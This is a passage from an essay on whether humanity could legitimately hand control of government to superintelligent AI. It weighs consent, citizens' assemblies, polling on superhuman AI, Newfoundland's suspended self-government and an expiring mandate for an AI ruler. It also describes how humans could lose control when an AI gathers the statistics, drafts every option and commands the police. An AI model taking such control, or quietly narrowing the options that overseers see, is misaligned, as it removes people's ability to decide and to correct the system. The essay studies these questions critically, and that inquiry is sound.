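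Mowshowitz's objection is about what is possible, and it does not give anyone a right to hand over control. If he is right, though, permission must be sought earlier than most people suppose, because whoever builds a superintelligence would in effect be deciding on a handover, whatever they promised about elections afterwards. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues against Amodei that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such a technology, whereas companies ask only how people would like it adjusted. About a thousand Americans once helped revise the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. The reply that nobody voted on the steam engine either is weak if superintelligence might end effective voting.

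### Worth and consent

Some people who welcome a transfer of control have tried to define when it would be acceptable. Daniel Faggella, who promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", thinks an AI must have two traits to deserve to inherit the future. The first is consciousness, with experiences at least as rich as ours. The second is autopoiesis, a term from biology for the way a living thing keeps producing itself. He uses it to mean a capacity to develop new powers and new kinds of value without limit. He doubts that the current race between companies will produce such an AI, and wants international coordination first.

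These criteria would exclude the unfeeling chess machine, but they apply to the successor and not to the transfer. A successor could meet them and still take control wrongly, just as a thief who would take better care of a painting than its owner has still stolen it. Faggella's definition does require people to hand over control gladly, but he would be glad to do so long before most people would. The criteria also leave out kindness to humans, so a successor could meet both without caring about us.

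Humanity's consent would be hard to obtain. A unanimous vote of eight billion people is impossible, and a majority vote would let some people give away what belongs to others. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments. Such assemblies can deal with divisive questions. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But the Irish assembly only advised, and voters could reverse their decision. An assembly of a thousand people for the whole world would have one member for every eight million people, which might be enough representation to justify limiting the pace of AI development but hardly enough to justify abolishing human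 government.

Silence is evidence of consent only if people can realistically object. This limits Madison's idea of tacit assent, by which people who went on living contentedly under machine rule could count as having agreed to it. David Hume had already answered this kind of argument in 1748, comparing it to the claim that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

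### What people say when asked

Pollsters have rarely asked people directly whether they would accept being succeeded. The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber came fairly close in "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019), a series of experiments with 2,507 British and American participants. They adapted a question of Parfit's, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was far greater than the difference between the first two, because extinction also removes all later generations. Only 23% of those who got the basic version agreed that it was greater.

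The share of participants who saw the step to complete extinction as the greater loss rose to 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and to 77% when the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future. It was 44% when the victims were zebras. People seem to think first of the deaths, and to notice the loss of a future mainly when there are no deaths or when someone describes the future to them. In the infertility version, which most resembles a peaceful replacement, about half did not see complete extinction as the greater loss. But nobody told them that conscious machines would carry on, so the study doesn't show whether this would have made extinction seem better.

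Another survey, by IE University in Madrid in 2021, asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. In the European countries 51% were in favour, including 66% in Spain, though 69% in Britain were against. In China 75% were in favour, and in the United States 60% were against. Low opinions of politicians probably explain some of the support. An algorithm with a few seats could also still be outvoted.

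Americans are more hostile when the question is about superhuman machines. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to artificial minds, surveyed 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. These are quick answers to unfamiliar questions and might change, but they make it hard to claim that the public has already agreed to a handover, even tacitly.

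### Taking it back, or staying out

Later people cannot consent in advance, so the best substitute is to let them undo what earlier people did. Newfoundland shows that this is possible among humans. In 1933 its parliament, facing bankruptcy, voted without a referendum to suspend self-government. From 1934 a governor and six commissioners, all appointed by Britain, ran the island. Britain promised to restore self-government once the island could support itself and its people asked. When Newfoundlanders voted in 1948, 14% chose to keep the commission, and in a second round a narrow majority chose to join Canada.

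After fourteen years, Newfoundlanders could again choose how they were governed, because Britain kept its promise and many of them still remembered how to run a government. Neither condition is certain to hold after a handover to superintelligent machines. Nobody would be strong enough to make the machines give power back, and after two centuries people might no longer know how to govern, so a written right to take back control would be of little use by then.

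According to Chin and colleagues, staying in control requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. If an AI collects the statistics, drafts the options and commands the police, humans depend on it at every point in the loop. Control also exists at different levels, so people can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a minister who lets software schedule the trains still decides whether there should be a railway.

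This makes Amodei's distinction more exact. Automating a task leaves people in control as long as they set the larger goal, can tell whether the machine is serving it and can stop the machine if it isn't. But automating enough separate tasks can amount to handing over government. Smith warns that systems that prepare the record can settle which questions reach an official before she exercises any judgement. A finance minister may decide very little, even if she chooses freely among three budgets, when the same AI wrote all of them.

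The table applies Jefferson and Madison's two questions to several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does it bind later people? | Does it give away what they would have held? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does tasks and people set the goals | no | no, while people can still judge the results |
| AI protects a constitution against coups | yes, unless they can amend it | partly |
| AI governs on a mandate that expires every nineteen years | until it expires | no, if the AI really steps down |
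| AI governs permanently | yes | yes |
| Everyone agrees to peaceful replacement | there are none to bind | there are none to hold it |

Jefferson proposed that laws expire after nineteen years, a limit that makes more sense for an AI's mandate than it did for ordinary laws. Madison worried about the gap when a government expires, and the end of an AI's mandate would still leave one if nobody else was ready to govern. People could reduce this problem by keeping humans in charge of some departments, which would be less efficient but would give officials practice.

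People who decline may also need protection from people who accept. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to merge with machines, as saying that anyone who chose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". The Amish have managed to decline a good deal. They could stay out of high school because the US Supreme Court, which they did not control, ruled in 1972 that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school after the eighth grade. People who declined a handover would likewise depend on the machines for protection, and they could not opt out by staying at home, because everyone in a country lives under the same laws.

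The fairest way to begin would be with a single city, which could vote to let an AI run its government for ten years, with a date set for the next vote and money for anyone who wanted to leave. Everyone else could watch what happened. A failure would do limited damage, and a success would give defenders of a handover some evidence for their first premise. But the experiment would stop being voluntary if the city became so rich that its neighbours had to copy it or lose their businesses. They would then be in the position of Hume's man on the ship, who was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.
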